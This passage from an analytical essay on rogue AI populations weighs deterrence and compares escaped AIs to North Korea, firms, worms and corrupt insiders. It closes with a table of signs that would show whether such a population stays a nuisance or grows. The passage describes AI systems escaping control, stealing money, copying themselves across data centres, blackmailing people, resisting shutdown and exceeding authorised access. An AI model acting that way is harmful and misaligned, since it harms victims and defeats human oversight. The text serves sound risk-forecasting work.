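Deterrence may fail too. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* argues that an uncontrolled AI might not weigh costs as people do, and that sanctions, lawsuits and even force could have little effect on it. But the paper also describes such an AI as self-preserving, so it would have something to lose. Deterrence is difficult because people would try to shut the AI down however it behaved, which leaves it no reason to behave well. To deter it, somebody would have to make a credible offer to leave it alone, which few governments would want to do.

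### States, firms, worms and insiders

Hendrycks and colleagues treat terrorists as a separate danger and compare an escaped AI to North Korea, which has stolen billions of dollars through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. They think an advanced AI could do the same on a larger scale, use the money to run copies of itself in scattered data centres, and blackmail people with material from hacked cameras and private messages.

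North Korea is a good comparison for how a rogue AI population might get income, since both would be shut out of normal finance and could steal from a distance. It is a poor comparison for technology, because North Korea built nuclear weapons using its territory, its factories and an army that discourages attacks on them. A rogue AI population would have stolen money but no protected sites.

Some sceptics argue that a rogue AI population, like North Korea's weapons programme, would be a problem but would fall ever further behind the leading powers. Even if they are right, the population could still be dangerous, just as North Korea's bombs are dangerous without being as good as America's.

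Firms are a better guide to growth through honest work. They rent computers, sell services and reinvest what they earn, as Segerie's agents would. But AI developers have paid for much of their computing with investors' money, long before they earned enough to cover it. A rogue population could not openly raise billions from investors or borrow against its assets, so it would have to grow from its own income.

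Computer worms are a better guide to how rogue AIs might survive. An ordinary worm uses a fixed set of methods and stops spreading once enough people fix the flaws it exploits. The AI-driven worm that Clark describes can switch to other methods when one fails, and it has no central server for defenders to shut down. He suggests that people may need to release their own agents onto the internet to fight such worms. But a worm that spreads widely only gains more computers, and most of them are poorly suited to training a frontier model.

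A corrupt insider may be the most useful comparison for the near future. *Signals in the Noise* gives priority to agents that an institution deploys with authorised access to its purchasing, logistics or finances, and that gradually exceed their instructions. These agents don't need stolen compute or a false identity, which is why some sceptics about rogue populations worry more about them. No armed group in START's project had a similar position, so we can learn little about it from the history of armed groups.

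### Signs of nuisance or growth

Several developments would help to show which way a rogue population was heading.

| What to watch | Would favour "nuisance" | Would favour "growth" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income | Agents fail to cover the cost of their compute | Agents cover it for months without human help |
| Response to a clean-up | Numbers fall and stay low | Numbers recover, and the agents use new methods |
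| Compute | Small models on hacked household devices | Long-term use of thousands of data-centre chips |
| Source of better models | Only what developers publish | Repeated thefts of frontier models |
| The agents' own research | New tools for old tricks | A model clearly better than the one they started with |
| Training technology | Frontier runs need ever larger sites | Scattered, ordinary chips become good enough |
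| Sponsors | Governments and cloud companies cut agents off | At least one shelters them |

Research by the agents themselves would be the most informative sign, because everything else in the table could happen while they still depended on other people's models. It would also be one of the hardest signs to observe from outside.

Counts of incidents are much less useful. Companies are deploying more agents every month, so the number that misbehave could rise even if none became independent. Survival alone would not settle the question either, since the Greek group 17 November survived for 27 years and developed almost nothing.
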